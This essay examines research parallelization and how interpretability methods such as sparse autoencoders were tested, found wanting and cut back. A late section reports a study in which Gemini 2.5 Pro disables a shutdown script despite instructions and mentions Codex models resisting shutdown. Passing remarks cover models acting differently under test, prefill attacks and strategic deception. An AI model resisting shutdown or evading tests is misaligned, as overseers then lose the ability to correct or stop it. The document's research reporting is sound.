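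In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI, 2026), Trammell finds it implausible that a large enough field could progress at any speed, as a fixed exponent implies. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

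Trammell therefore adds a second limit to the usual models. At any moment, a field can use only as much research effort as its "parallelization technology" allows researchers to divide, coordinate and combine. If a field's tools and habits allow only 100 researchers to work usefully at once, 1,000 will make progress no faster. An accurate simulator of the factory would raise the limit by letting engineers test many changes at once.

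The limit has two sources. First, some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, as in training a network, so more computers allow more experiments but don't shorten any of them. Second, people have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Unlike Soares's 25 years, this limit can change, but changing it requires research that is also limited.

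Trammell is mainly concerned with what happens if AI systems take over research and their numbers grow very fast. If parallelization technology keeps up with the supply of effort, progress can accelerate as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly than the supply of effort grows, but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

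Trammell's argument is about what models leave out, and he does not measure the limit. He thinks that in the past a lack of researchers has usually held progress back more than a lack of ways to use them, so the limit may rarely have mattered to a small field. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to see when added agents mostly duplicate work.

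### When many people can look for a failure at once

These models mostly describe a search for something that works, but the same arithmetic applies to a search for flaws. If a method has a flaw and ten groups working in parallel each run an independent check with a 20% chance of exposing it, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will.

Parallel testing works only if the method is already good enough to judge. Several teams can try different improvements at once, but if each version depends on what people learned from the last, the versions have to be built one after another, as in the sequence that took 54 months.

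Testing in parallel also requires people to think of the checks before they know how any of them will turn out. A check that needs only existing models, data and baselines can start at once, but one that makes sense only after a strange result has to wait for that result. People can easily misjudge in hindsight whether a check could have come earlier, because it looks obvious once somebody has run it. Better evidence is that someone proposed it at the time or ran something very similar.

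Parallel checks should rest on different assumptions, or ten groups may all miss the same flaw. Parallel testing also works better when a check can expose a fault in one part of a method before the rest is finished. If faults appear only in the complete system, there is far less work to divide among the groups.

Running more checks produces more false alarms. If a sound method has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent checks, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Somebody then has to find out whether the failure is real, which they can't start doing until the first result is in. The more checks a field runs at once, the more it needs people who can investigate failures quickly.

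Persuasion can be partly parallel too. Several groups can reach negative results independently, and together these may convince people whom one result would not, as happened at Google DeepMind. This works best if researchers have agreed beforehand on what would count as a failure. Otherwise, they start arguing about whether the test was fair only after it is done, and adding more testers won't necessarily shorten the argument.

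## Could these failures have been found in parallel?

Each of the five cases below has a start and a first setback that can be dated. The dates come from the papers, or from posts where the researchers published no paper.

| Case | First publication | First strong negative result | Months between | Known change of course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace patching | March 2023 (distributed alignment search) | November 2023 (Makelov and colleagues) | 8 | None, still in use |
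| Fact localisation | February 2022 (causal tracing and ROME) | January 2023 (Hase and colleagues) | 11 | None with a date |
| Steering vectors | August 2023 (Turner and colleagues) | July 2024 (Tan and colleagues) | 11 | None, still recommended |
| Causal scrubbing | December 2022 (Redwood Research) | December 2022 (Redwood's scores for its own explanations) | 0 | Redwood left interpretability a few months later |
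| Sparse autoencoders | October 2023 (*Towards Monosemanticity*) | January 2025 (AxBench) | 15 | Google DeepMind cut back in March 2025, after 17 months |

### Why an interval is not a delay

The field did not lose the full 45 months that the five intervals add up to, because the intervals overlap and people did other work during them. Nanda, for example, co-wrote the paper on the subspace illusion when the SAE interval had barely begun. Some of the work done within the intervals was also useful, such as the SAEs that people still use to find faults in datasets. To know how much delay a flawed method caused, we would have to know what its users would have done instead, and some of that would have failed too.

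The table also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet, which tend to have the longest intervals. Suppose five flawed methods appear on the same day, and their flaws come to light after 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 months. Someone who looks back after 30 months sees three failures with an average interval of 14 months, but the average for all five is about 37 months.

The intervals depend on their start dates, which are partly a matter of choice. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025 that a 2021 paper from Facebook's AI researchers had already used the idea behind SAEs, but that Facebook did not continue the work. The SAE interval is more than three years if we count from that paper, and six months if we count from the release of Gemma Scope, the open SAEs that AxBench tested. The steering interval shrinks from 11 months to seven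 if we count from Rimsky and colleagues' recipe. The causal scrubbing interval is zero because Redwood had tried the method on its own explanations before publishing it, but it is a year if we count from the standard account of induction heads, published in December 2021.

The end dates are also uncertain, because people can disagree about what makes a negative result strong. Farrell and colleagues, for example, had disappointing results with SAEs in October 2024, three months before AxBench, but only for unlearning on two small models.

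### What DeepMind's team says about 2024

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team write that they spent much of 2024 researching SAEs, which proved disappointing. They had hoped that SAEs would turn any activation into something a person could read. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, until about April 2024, they feel they learned little either way about whether this was possible.

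They saw that SAEs did not fail when researchers applied them to frontier models, and they found designs that reconstructed activations better with the same number of active latents. But they did not know how good a reconstruction had to be, or how a given error would affect anything they wanted to do. They now think they made "significant tactical errors", and that they would have progressed much faster if they had measured performance on tasks instead of reconstruction and sparsity.

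The Google DeepMind team wrote its account to argue for judging research by tasks, so it had a reason to stress how not doing so had set it back. But the team also published a progress update in the spring of 2024, when it had no such conclusion to defend. In that update, it named scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic science on them as its two main goals. Much of the update concerns how to train SAEs. For example, the team tested an Anthropic technique for reviving latents that never activate, found that it did worse than the existing remedy, improved it until it was competitive, and saw no compelling reason to switch. The team also tried to train SAEs on toy models with known answers, but one kind of model was too hard to make realistic, and the other was too simple to be an interesting substitute for a language model.

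The update therefore supports the later account. It also shows that the team knew about the measurement problem at the time, since they complained that they had no ground truth and that experiments on language models were slow. One of their experiments came close to testing usefulness. They compared steering vectors built from SAE latents with those of Turner and colleagues. The SAE vectors sometimes worked better, but at other times the team struggled to get them to work. This could have become a systematic comparison nine months before AxBench, but the update presents it as one preliminary result among many.

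Neither account gives the number of people who worked on SAEs or how long they spent, so we can't convert the calendar time into person-time. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast, mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Nanda said SAEs were "a bit of a craze" for most of 2024. A month of delay in 2024 therefore probably used up far more labour than a month of delay in 2021.

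### Where the time went in the first four cases

The subspace patching illusion arises when an optimiser searches for a direction whose patch has the desired effect, so nobody could have found it in DAS before DAS existed. After that, testing for it took little work. The three-neuron example is simple enough to work out on paper, and patching the whole component takes one more experiment. Eight months is not long to notice the problem, work out the theory, test it on GPT-2 and write it up, so most of that time was probably spent on the work.

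In this case, the attempt to persuade others led to an argument that is still unresolved. The group behind DAS replied two months later and rejected the word "illusion". Tanyel and Ayvaz explained only in 2026 why one direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation. Their explanation uses little more than the angle between two vectors, so someone could have derived it in 2023, but the question it answers arose from the earlier dispute. Each paper in this part of the history responded to the previous one.

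Fact localisation is the clearest case of a test that could have started immediately. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing and the ROME editing method together, so anyone who repeated both could have checked whether the tracing results predicted how well the edits worked, but that check took 11 months to appear.

Another problem with ROME required a different check. In the excerpts that Wiblin published, Nanda compares a model's factual memory to a database. An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome could replace the old record, or it could leave that record in place and add enough new ones to drown it out. The added records can affect unrelated answers. If someone tells the edited model that they love the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, it may answer "Rome". A single odd prompt can reveal the fault, but somebody first has to suspect that the edit adds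 a fact without removing the old one.

In this case, there is no clear point at which researchers have been persuaded. Nanda thinks people who work on unlearning still make the same mistake, because they often suppress knowledge but describe it as removed. He suggests renaming the field "knowledge suppression".

Steering vectors took little time to build. Testing them on inputs one by one needed nothing new, but researchers mostly didn't do it. Few people had to be persuaded to give anything up, because an unreliable steering vector is still useful for some purposes.

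Causal scrubbing was the reverse. Most of the work went into building the test, and it gave bad scores almost as soon as it ran. Redwood took a few months to decide what the scores meant. Nearly all the remaining time went into trying to persuade others, most of whom never adopted Redwood's standard.

One of them was Nanda, who took part in the December 2023 dialogue with Greenblatt and colleagues. The first SAE results had made the sceptics in that dialogue somewhat more hopeful but had not changed their overall view. Nanda's team then spent much of the following year on SAEs. When the team gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering, it thanked Shlegeris and Greenblatt, among others, for having made many of the same points earlier.

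In 2023 the team had a reasonable answer to Redwood's low scores, even though those scores look like a warning that went unheeded for two years. The scores were for explanations that people had pieced together by hand from components that each do several things, and SAEs were supposed to supply better components. Someone could have accepted all of Redwood's results and still thought SAEs were worth a year's work.

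### What could have happened side by side

Much of what was needed to test SAEs existed before SAEs did. Linear probes significantly predate mechanistic interpretability, as Nanda said on 80,000 Hours. Labelled data was also available. Kantamneni and colleagues had collected their datasets for other purposes, and discarded those that did not suit testing SAEs.

A reader commenting on the post by Smith and colleagues described a suitable comparison from 2023. It covered linear probes, differences of means and unsupervised methods such as PCA, both for classifying texts and for changing a model's behaviour. The researchers left out SAEs because these were only just appearing. A new person can add another method to a finished comparison without waiting for anyone.

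The idea of testing SAEs on a task also came early. Sam Marks, who now works at Anthropic, wrote under the same post that he had deliberately looked for applications that needed only a vague understanding of a model. In one, he and his colleagues used SAE latents to remove a classifier's spurious dependence on gender, without labelled data that isolated gender. He recalls telling Nanda about this way of choosing projects after the paper came out, and by April 2024 he was describing it as a core thesis of his research. Deleting certain words from the text was later found to work well on the same task. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he expected, though he still thinks SAEs could help where labelled data can't separate the right cue from the wrong one.

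Some doubts about SAEs came equally early. In a comment on the dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues, Lucius Bushnaq imagined a model that draws animals. Its first half turns a request into 50 numbers for traits such as furriness, size and tail length, and its second half draws an animal with those traits. An SAE trained on the second half might find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", because each request names only one animal. But the second half has no concept of a giraffe, and would draw a unicorn if given the right numbers. On this view, an SAE can find patterns in the data that the network does not use in its computation.

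Another commenter replied that language models are different because they perform a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. An SAE with limited capacity would then have to describe each task compactly, and might find the furriness and size variables. The commenters could not settle which description fits real models, but the thread shows how soon people could raise a serious objection. Bushnaq's comment was the highest-rated on the page.

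Marks and two colleagues had already trained SAEs on Pythia-70m with its weights randomised. Most of the resulting latents showed no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to single words. SAEs on the trained model looked much better, which was reassuring. Anthropic had run a similar check, but Greenblatt pointed out that its automatic interpretability scores were similar for the trained and random models until the researchers corrected for latents that respond to one word. In 2025, Heap and colleagues published a paper on the same weakness in these scores, using models up to about 100 times as large as Pythia-70m.

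Several groups then ran their tests at nearly the same time, and none needed another's results to start. The main negative results on unlearning, steering and probing appeared between October 2024 and March 2025, as did Apollo Research's result on deception. In April 2025, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* described another set of probes trained on SAE latents, in the hope that cleaner units would make better classifiers.

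### What had to come in order

A new method has to reach some minimum quality before a failure counts against it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that techniques which eventually prove excellent often start out much worse than alternatives that people have spent years improving. He therefore doesn't think researchers should drop a method just because it loses to a baseline. If SAEs had lost to a baseline in November 2023, the comparison would have been between the first version of a new method and a method whose essentials were decades old.

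Improving SAEs was partly serial, because researchers had to notice shrinkage before they could design Gated SAEs, and feature absorption before they could show that Matryoshka SAEs reduced it. At each point, supporters could say the latest flaw was fixable, and they were right about shrinkage. But nobody could tell from one generation of SAEs how many of the other flaws could be fixed.

The first probing results mildly favoured SAEs. Researchers could have started with a better way to pool raw activations, but the importance of this stronger baseline became obvious only after pooled latents appeared to beat the weaker one.

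The experiments with random networks also had to use models above a certain size. If more people had repeated Marks's experiment on a very small model, they would only have become more confident in a conclusion that did not hold for larger ones.

Nanda gave 80,000 Hours a more strictly sequential example. He had supervised a paper on how tiny networks perform a mathematical task called group composition, and it found evidence for the explanation he had expected. A second paper showed that this explanation was partly right but missed several important things. A third found that both papers were partly right and gave a more rigorous account. Nanda believes the third, though he isn't entirely sure. The second and third papers each needed an earlier one to correct, so ten teams working in parallel from the start would probably have produced only versions of the first or second paper.

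Some tests also could not be run until models showed the behaviour being tested. According to Google DeepMind's team, people had predicted for years that models would behave differently when they recognised a test, but nobody saw more than minor signs of it before 2025. The comparison in which SAEs failed to beat a simple steering vector on Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore could not have been run in 2024. This explanation is weaker for probing, because models could already read harmful requests and researchers could already label them.

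### Why one result was not enough

The DeepMind researchers would not have changed direction because of their own probing result alone. Nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs, so they thought no single failure should count for much, since one success or failure might only reflect a lucky or unlucky choice of task. They changed their minds because other groups also had negative results and convincing successes were hard to find anywhere.

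A small calculation shows why this is reasonable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that SAEs are broadly useful, and expects them to lose a given comparison with a baseline 40% of the time if they are useful and 90% of the time if they aren't. One loss lowers the 50% to 31%, and four independent losses lower it to about 4%. The numbers are invented, but with similar ones a sensible person could continue after the first loss and stop after the fourth.

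The real studies shared some researchers and SAEs, so they should have changed people's minds less than four independent negative results would. Still, four teams working at the same time can produce this evidence in the time one test takes.

Warnings had less effect when no test backed them. In the discussion of the DeepMind team's change of direction, one researcher recalled writing nearly a year earlier that ambitious interpretability wasn't working out, but said he had struggled to make the case concrete. Another commenter had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety problems and now called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He noted that a surprising number of readers disagreed with him even then. Most ambitious research fails, so a general prediction of failure gives researchers little reason to leave a particular programme, even if this failure was foreseeable.

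Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had made the March 2025 post slightly provocative to help the field shift away from SAEs. By July he thought the field had corrected itself a fair amount. But some readers wrongly concluded that he considered SAEs useless. A blunter message evidently spreads faster, but it also leads more people to act on a claim that the evidence doesn't support.

### The earliest date for comparing SAEs with probes

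The date when SAEs could first have been compared with linear probes isn't in any of these accounts, but public dates allow a rough estimate. The comparison requires a language model, labelled texts, a probe and a trained SAE, and all but the SAE were available before October 2023. The earliest possible date for a result is therefore the date a usable SAE became available plus the time needed to run the test.

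Kantamneni and Engels's work suggests two estimates of how long the test takes. Their first version, which was overly favourable, took two weeks. About four months seems a fair estimate for the whole process, including the corrections they published in February 2025. The table applies both estimates to three SAEs, assuming that someone starts testing each SAE as soon as it exists.

| SAE used | Available | Result after two weeks | Result after four months | Months before February 2025 |
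|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks's SAEs on Pythia-70m | December 2023 | January 2024 | April 2024 | 13 or 10 |
| DeepMind's Gated SAEs, on models up to 7 billion parameters | April 2024 | May 2024 | August 2024 | 9 or 6 |
| Gemma Scope, on Gemma 2 | End of July 2024 | August 2024 | November 2024 | 6 or 3 |

The first row is possible in principle, but a failure on such a small model would have persuaded few people. The second row applies to a laboratory that trained its own SAEs, and the third to outside researchers who depended on published ones. Under the four-month assumption, DeepMind could have had a sound answer about six months before Kantamneni and colleagues published theirs, and seven months before its own probing result. Outside researchers could have gained only about three months.

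These figures could be wrong in either direction. Four months may be too long, because a team that began with strong baselines would not have had to correct a first attempt. It may be too short for early 2024, when researchers were still writing the software and learning how to train SAEs reliably. The starting dates are publication dates, and DeepMind must have had its Gated SAEs somewhat before April, since the paper describes finished experiments on them.

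A test in the spring of 2024 would probably have given the same answer, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that more than a year of new SAE designs had brought little improvement on this task. But researchers could learn how little the later designs would help only by building them. In spring 2024, a method with the same bad score might still have been about to improve a great deal.

Running the same small test on each new design would have shown the lack of improvement as it happened. Several designs were available to compare by the summer of 2024, so researchers could in principle have seen the flat trend about half a year before anyone reported it.

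### Whether everyone was waiting for Gemma Scope

The results may have clustered in early 2025 because all these groups needed good public SAEs on a capable model and moved quickly once they had them. If so, the timing shows no avoidable delay.

The dates partly support this. The main negative studies all used Gemma Scope and appeared between three and eight months after its release, an ordinary length of time for research. No university group could have quickly built a replacement for Gemma Scope. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that it took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computing as training GPT-3.

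But the probing comparison did not need all of Gemma Scope, which covers every layer of several models. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments on one layer, and in 2026 Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE for one layer of a smaller Gemma model in half a day on one GPU. Training would have been slower with the hardware and software of early 2024, but groups that were already training SAEs, such as Marks's, could easily have trained a single SAE for the comparison.

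The explanation that teams were waiting for somebody else's SAEs fits the companies least well, because they had their own. DeepMind made Gemma Scope and had trained other SAEs before it. Anthropic had SAEs from 2023 and published its comparison of classifiers in October 2024, a year after *Towards Monosemanticity*. DeepMind's own explanation for the delay is that it was measuring the wrong things.

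Good SAEs were also not enough to determine the result of the comparison. The team that found SAE classifiers better on Gemma also used public SAEs, but according to Lamsiyah and colleagues, its raw-activation baseline used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues did not need a new SAE to build their stronger baseline.

The groups may have shared the view that SAEs should have to beat simpler methods. The studies had several researchers in common, so part of the cluster reflects a small circle of people deciding this at about the same time. That decision can also count as a precondition, but there was no technical reason for it to come in late 2024 instead of early 2024. Marks was already arguing for it in spring 2024.

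## Stopping earlier and the risk of stopping too early

In December 2025, nine months after cutting back its SAE research, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the working method it had since adopted. The team wanted to find out within weeks whether a project was failing. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argued that most research directions fail, so researchers need something that helps them "fail fast".

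### A goal, a task and two weeks

A project starts from what the team calls a North Star, a goal that would help advanced AI go well but that researchers usually can't study directly yet, such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests. Researchers then pick a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that tracks progress towards the goal. Success on a good proxy task would persuade them that they had come closer. The team sees no clear goal behind reducing the reconstruction error of SAEs, so it considers this a poor proxy task.

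Next, researchers try the simplest methods that might work, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, linear probes and steering vectors. They develop something new only when these fail.

A project that starts from curiosity gets a fixed period, ideally two weeks, for exploring without a task. At the end, the researchers look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. They should be able to state the result without using interpretability concepts. For example, finding that steering with a vector makes the model blackmail people more often is better evidence than finding that a latent seems to represent awareness of being tested, which is weak. If they find no such task, they can extend the project once, for another fixed period.

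The team followed these steps in its study of a model that resisted shutdown. It wanted to find out whether an AI system that appears to misbehave is really misaligned or has a harmless reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro solves maths problems in a computer terminal and runs a command to get each new one. It learns that the computer will shut down if it asks for another problem, but it can disable the shutdown script, which is also in the terminal. Models sometimes disable the script even when the instructions explicitly tell them to allow the shutdown.

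The proxy task was to find a small change to the prompt that would stop the behaviour. The researchers first read the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. The model seemed confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. If that confusion was the cause, telling the model which instruction mattered more should make it comply. They added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and the model always complied. They stopped there, without examining the network's activations.

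Testing a clearer prompt was quick, but it leaves some doubt about whether the model was confused. A confused model would comply with the clearer prompt, but so might one whose preference for finishing its work is weak enough for a firm order to override. The team also reports that Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

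Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. One commenter on the team's post gave the example of prefill attacks, in which researchers write the start of a model's answer ("My secret plan is") and let the model continue. These work partly because current models are not prepared for them, so a test on current models may favour a method that will soon stop working. The commenter suggested testing the method on a model that has been taught about the attack.

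### Curiosity without a task

In a comment on the team's post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that constantly asking about impact steers people away from it. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before developing them, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might succeed within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from the incremental approaches Ngo was criticising. Ngo then clarified that he had aimed his harshest criticism at other parts of AI safety. He considers mechanistic interpretability one of only two parts of the field that seem robustly good.

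The team had already conceded part of this objection, accepting that basic science may have "heavier tails", meaning a few undirected projects may prove enormously valuable even if most achieve little. Its members disagree about how much weight to give this. They want some researchers to work this way, but think curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies.

The DeepMind researchers also describe a successful project that their own rules might have ended. Researchers supervised by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic started with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chat model plays. They spent a month or two without a clear goal before noticing a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. This gave them their first measurable questions, such as whether holding the activation high along that direction makes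 the model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind researchers think the project might have made no progress if it had started with proxy tasks. They consider Lindsey's team a justified exception because it has good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to find.

Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) replied to the team with the story of Galileo. In 1609 Galileo showed the Venetian senate that his telescope could reveal ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason. A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, since he had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time, and Bau agreed and revised the essay. The revised story fits the DeepMind method better than Bau intended, because Galileo started with an important question, built his first telescope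 within days of hearing about the invention, and was sketching the moon the same year.

The main disagreement is about whether long research programmes can be divided into short steps. The DeepMind team believes they generally can. Soares's account of science, in which people work with subtly wrong concepts for years before anyone can state better ones, implies that some can't. If he is right, researchers who check their progress after two weeks may find nothing to measure in the work that takes the most serial time. But the team's time limit applies only to one approach, so researchers can try another approach to the same problem, and the team accepts longer limits where experiments are slow.

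### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao also published in December 2025, defends the goal that DeepMind's team had given up. Gao thinks it may still be possible to understand neural networks fully, though he admits it may not be. He compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas full understanding would be like using a debugger, which can reveal all at once that several assumptions were wrong. Full understanding would matter most where researchers can't distinguish two explanations by behaviour alone, for instance when a model may be scheming. It would also help with future systems, because people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of seeing when it is about to fail.

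Gao also argues that researchers can get feedback on ambitious work. They can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their written explanations and see whether the model still performs well, or apply causal scrubbing to a proposed circuit. He admits that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures available.

This is a serious weakness, because if every method scores zero, researchers can't use the measure to tell which of two methods is better. They then have to use weaker measures, as SAE researchers did with reconstruction error. Gao thinks the field can move gradually from weaker measures to stronger ones. He also recognises that nobody wants to publish a result that looks worse because the test was stricter. Much the same problem kept people from using causal scrubbing. He says the field should value rigour more, but doesn't say how to bring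 that about.

One commenter thought full understanding was unattainable because no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter argued that even answering one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. If Gao would accept answers that are more reliable but not certain, the commenter saw little reason to call the programme ambitious. But the commenter liked most of the research Gao recommended, so they may disagree more about how much to promise than about which research to do.

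The undated post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the opposite criticism of the DeepMind approach. It argues that interpretability methods take extra work, but researchers judge them against simpler methods that don't use the model's internals. Researchers then keep the methods that win this comparison, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model. This fairly describes what such tests select for, though DeepMind's team also accepts tasks that test understanding, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

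Jacob Steinhardt takes an intermediate position in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. He thinks the pragmatic approach neglects how networks build complicated computations from simpler ones, while the ambitious approach is indirect and may be impossible. He would train an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of a network's internals, such as predicting what the network will do from its activations. In his group's version, one part compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, which people can inspect, and another part answers questions using only that list. Researchers can measure performance on the task, but the assistant may capture much more about the network than its users understand.

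### Two ways to be wrong

Under a time limit, researchers may still persist too long with a bad idea, or may drop a good one too early. Suppose a field has 100 ideas, 20 of them good, and one researcher works on each. Eight of the good ideas produce a convincing result within two weeks, 14 within eight weeks and 19 within 26 weeks. The bad ideas never produce one, so researchers work on them until the time limit.

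| Time limit | Good ideas dropped | Weeks spent on bad ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 12 | 160 |
| 8 weeks | 6 | 640 |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 2,080 |

Raising the limit from two weeks to eight saves six good ideas but adds 480 weeks of work on bad ones, or 80 weeks for each idea saved. Raising it again to 26 weeks saves five more and adds 288 weeks of such work for each. If a good idea is worth 60 weeks of work, the two-week limit is the best of the three.

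Heavy tails can reverse this. If one of the six ideas that the eight-week limit saves is worth 1,000 weeks and the others are worth 60 each, the total is 1,300, far more than the extra 480 weeks. But this holds only if the exceptional idea is slow, because the short limit also keeps any idea that produces a result within two weeks. Ngo's argument therefore depends on the most valuable ideas being slow to show results as well as hard to predict.

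Researchers can do better than a fixed limit if they can recognise promising work before it is finished. Suppose that after two weeks, four of the six good ideas that need up to eight weeks look promising, but so do eight of the 80 bad ones. Extending only the promising ideas to eight weeks saves four good ideas and spends 48 more weeks on bad ones. That is 12 weeks for each good idea saved, compared with 80 if every idea were extended.

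This saving depends on what researchers check. SAEs kept improving on reconstruction and sparsity during 2024, so they would probably have passed a fortnightly check on those measures. Testing on a task is not a complete safeguard either. The first comparison by Kantamneni and Engels took two weeks and favoured SAE probes, but that advantage largely disappeared after more work. A short check can also lead researchers to drop a good idea.

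Stopping too early is also harder to notice than stopping too late. People who persist with a bad idea often find out eventually, but nobody learns what a dropped idea would have become unless someone picks it up again. It therefore helps if teams don't all follow the same rule. Under the two-week limit, a good idea has a 60% chance of being dropped. If four teams try it independently, the chance that all four drop it is 13%. If they all stop for the same reason, that chance could be as high as 60%.

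### Sparse networks, tried again

By 2023, Anthropic's interpretability group had given up on training models without superposition, after finding that training can favour neurons with two meanings even when few neurons are active. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues returned to the goal of building models that are easier to understand in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), but they mainly restricted the connections between neurons instead of the number of active neurons. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 in their sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

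They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

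The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, and another detects which kind of mark opened it. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

A circuit for nested lists allowed a more interesting test. It roughly averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. In a simplified version, two brackets in 20 tokens give 0.1 and one gives 0.05, so a threshold between the two identifies a nested list. But two brackets in 100 tokens give only 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. DeepMind's team counts this kind of prediction as a valid proxy task, so the ambitious project also passed a pragmatic test.

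The method is still far from explaining a frontier model. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to ever match dense models' efficiency. The researchers studied only three circuits closely, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Many components still have more than one meaning, so the results don't refute Anthropic's reason for stopping.

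They also began to connect sparse models to existing dense ones by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. This method could eventually let researchers study a small part of a dense model's behaviour, such as deception, without building a sparse copy of everything it does.

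In 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained one at a time, which was not true of dense models. This supports the claim that sparse training makes models easier to understand, but DeepMind's team sees no sign that sparse models will become cheap enough to use at the frontier.

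### Gemma Scope 2

DeepMind's SAE work shows that a team can stop developing a method and still help others use it. In December 2025, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying that it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters for the project. But Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms that basic research on SAEs remained a lower priority.

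The release also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. They make it easier to trace how latents in one layer affect latents in later layers. Some design choices address known faults in SAEs. The team used a version of the Matryoshka method in training to reduce feature absorption, and trained the SAEs for chat models on conversations that included the models' own replies. For some settings, the team also trained SAEs from additional random seeds so that other researchers can check which latents recur across seeds.

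The *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) says that there is still no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. It mostly reports reconstruction, sparsity and automatic interpretability scores, and leaves open the problem of finding tasks on which SAEs can be compared with simple baselines. Although the usefulness of SAEs is still unsettled, releasing so many of them reduces the harm if the team was wrong to cut back, because other people can continue without training everything again. The release could also draw more people into work that the team thinks already had too many.

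Researchers were using the new tools within months. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used them to study how further training changes a model, one of the questions McDougall and colleagues had suggested. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used them to test whether automatic descriptions of latents still hold when a text's language, script or wording changes. Other groups continued to train and test SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluated both Gemma Scope collections and Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs released in 2026 for another model family. These studies show that SAEs remain in use, but they don't overturn the earlier comparisons with linear probes.

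*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that some checks on new SAEs could be done with much less training. In one comparison on Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on a hundredth of the usual data had an automatic interpretability score of 0.703, compared with 0.712 for an SAE trained on all of it. The scores for classifying texts with a single latent were 0.756 and 0.805. A team could roughly estimate a design's scores long before training is finished. But these SAEs had about 1,300 latents active at a time, far more than usual, and similar scores do not guarantee that two SAEs have learned the same features.

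## Whether AI systems can find failures faster

Many of the tests that exposed these failures were routine, such as running a baseline, randomising a network or checking inputs one by one. AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it and act on the results, can now do much of this work. In *Prospects for Alignment Automation* (2025), Pfau and Irving argue that such agents will probably take over interpretability research, provided people can score the results automatically.

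### Rewarding methods for being useful

Pfau and Irving's proposal uses two agents. The first develops an interpretability method using a set of training tasks. The second applies the method to different tasks, and the first earns a reward if the method makes the second more accurate or reduces the computation it needs. One possible task is to predict which of several training examples would improve a model most. Researchers would have to find the right answers by brute force, but they could reuse those answers to score every method. Pfau and Irving guess that about 25 tasks would be enough.

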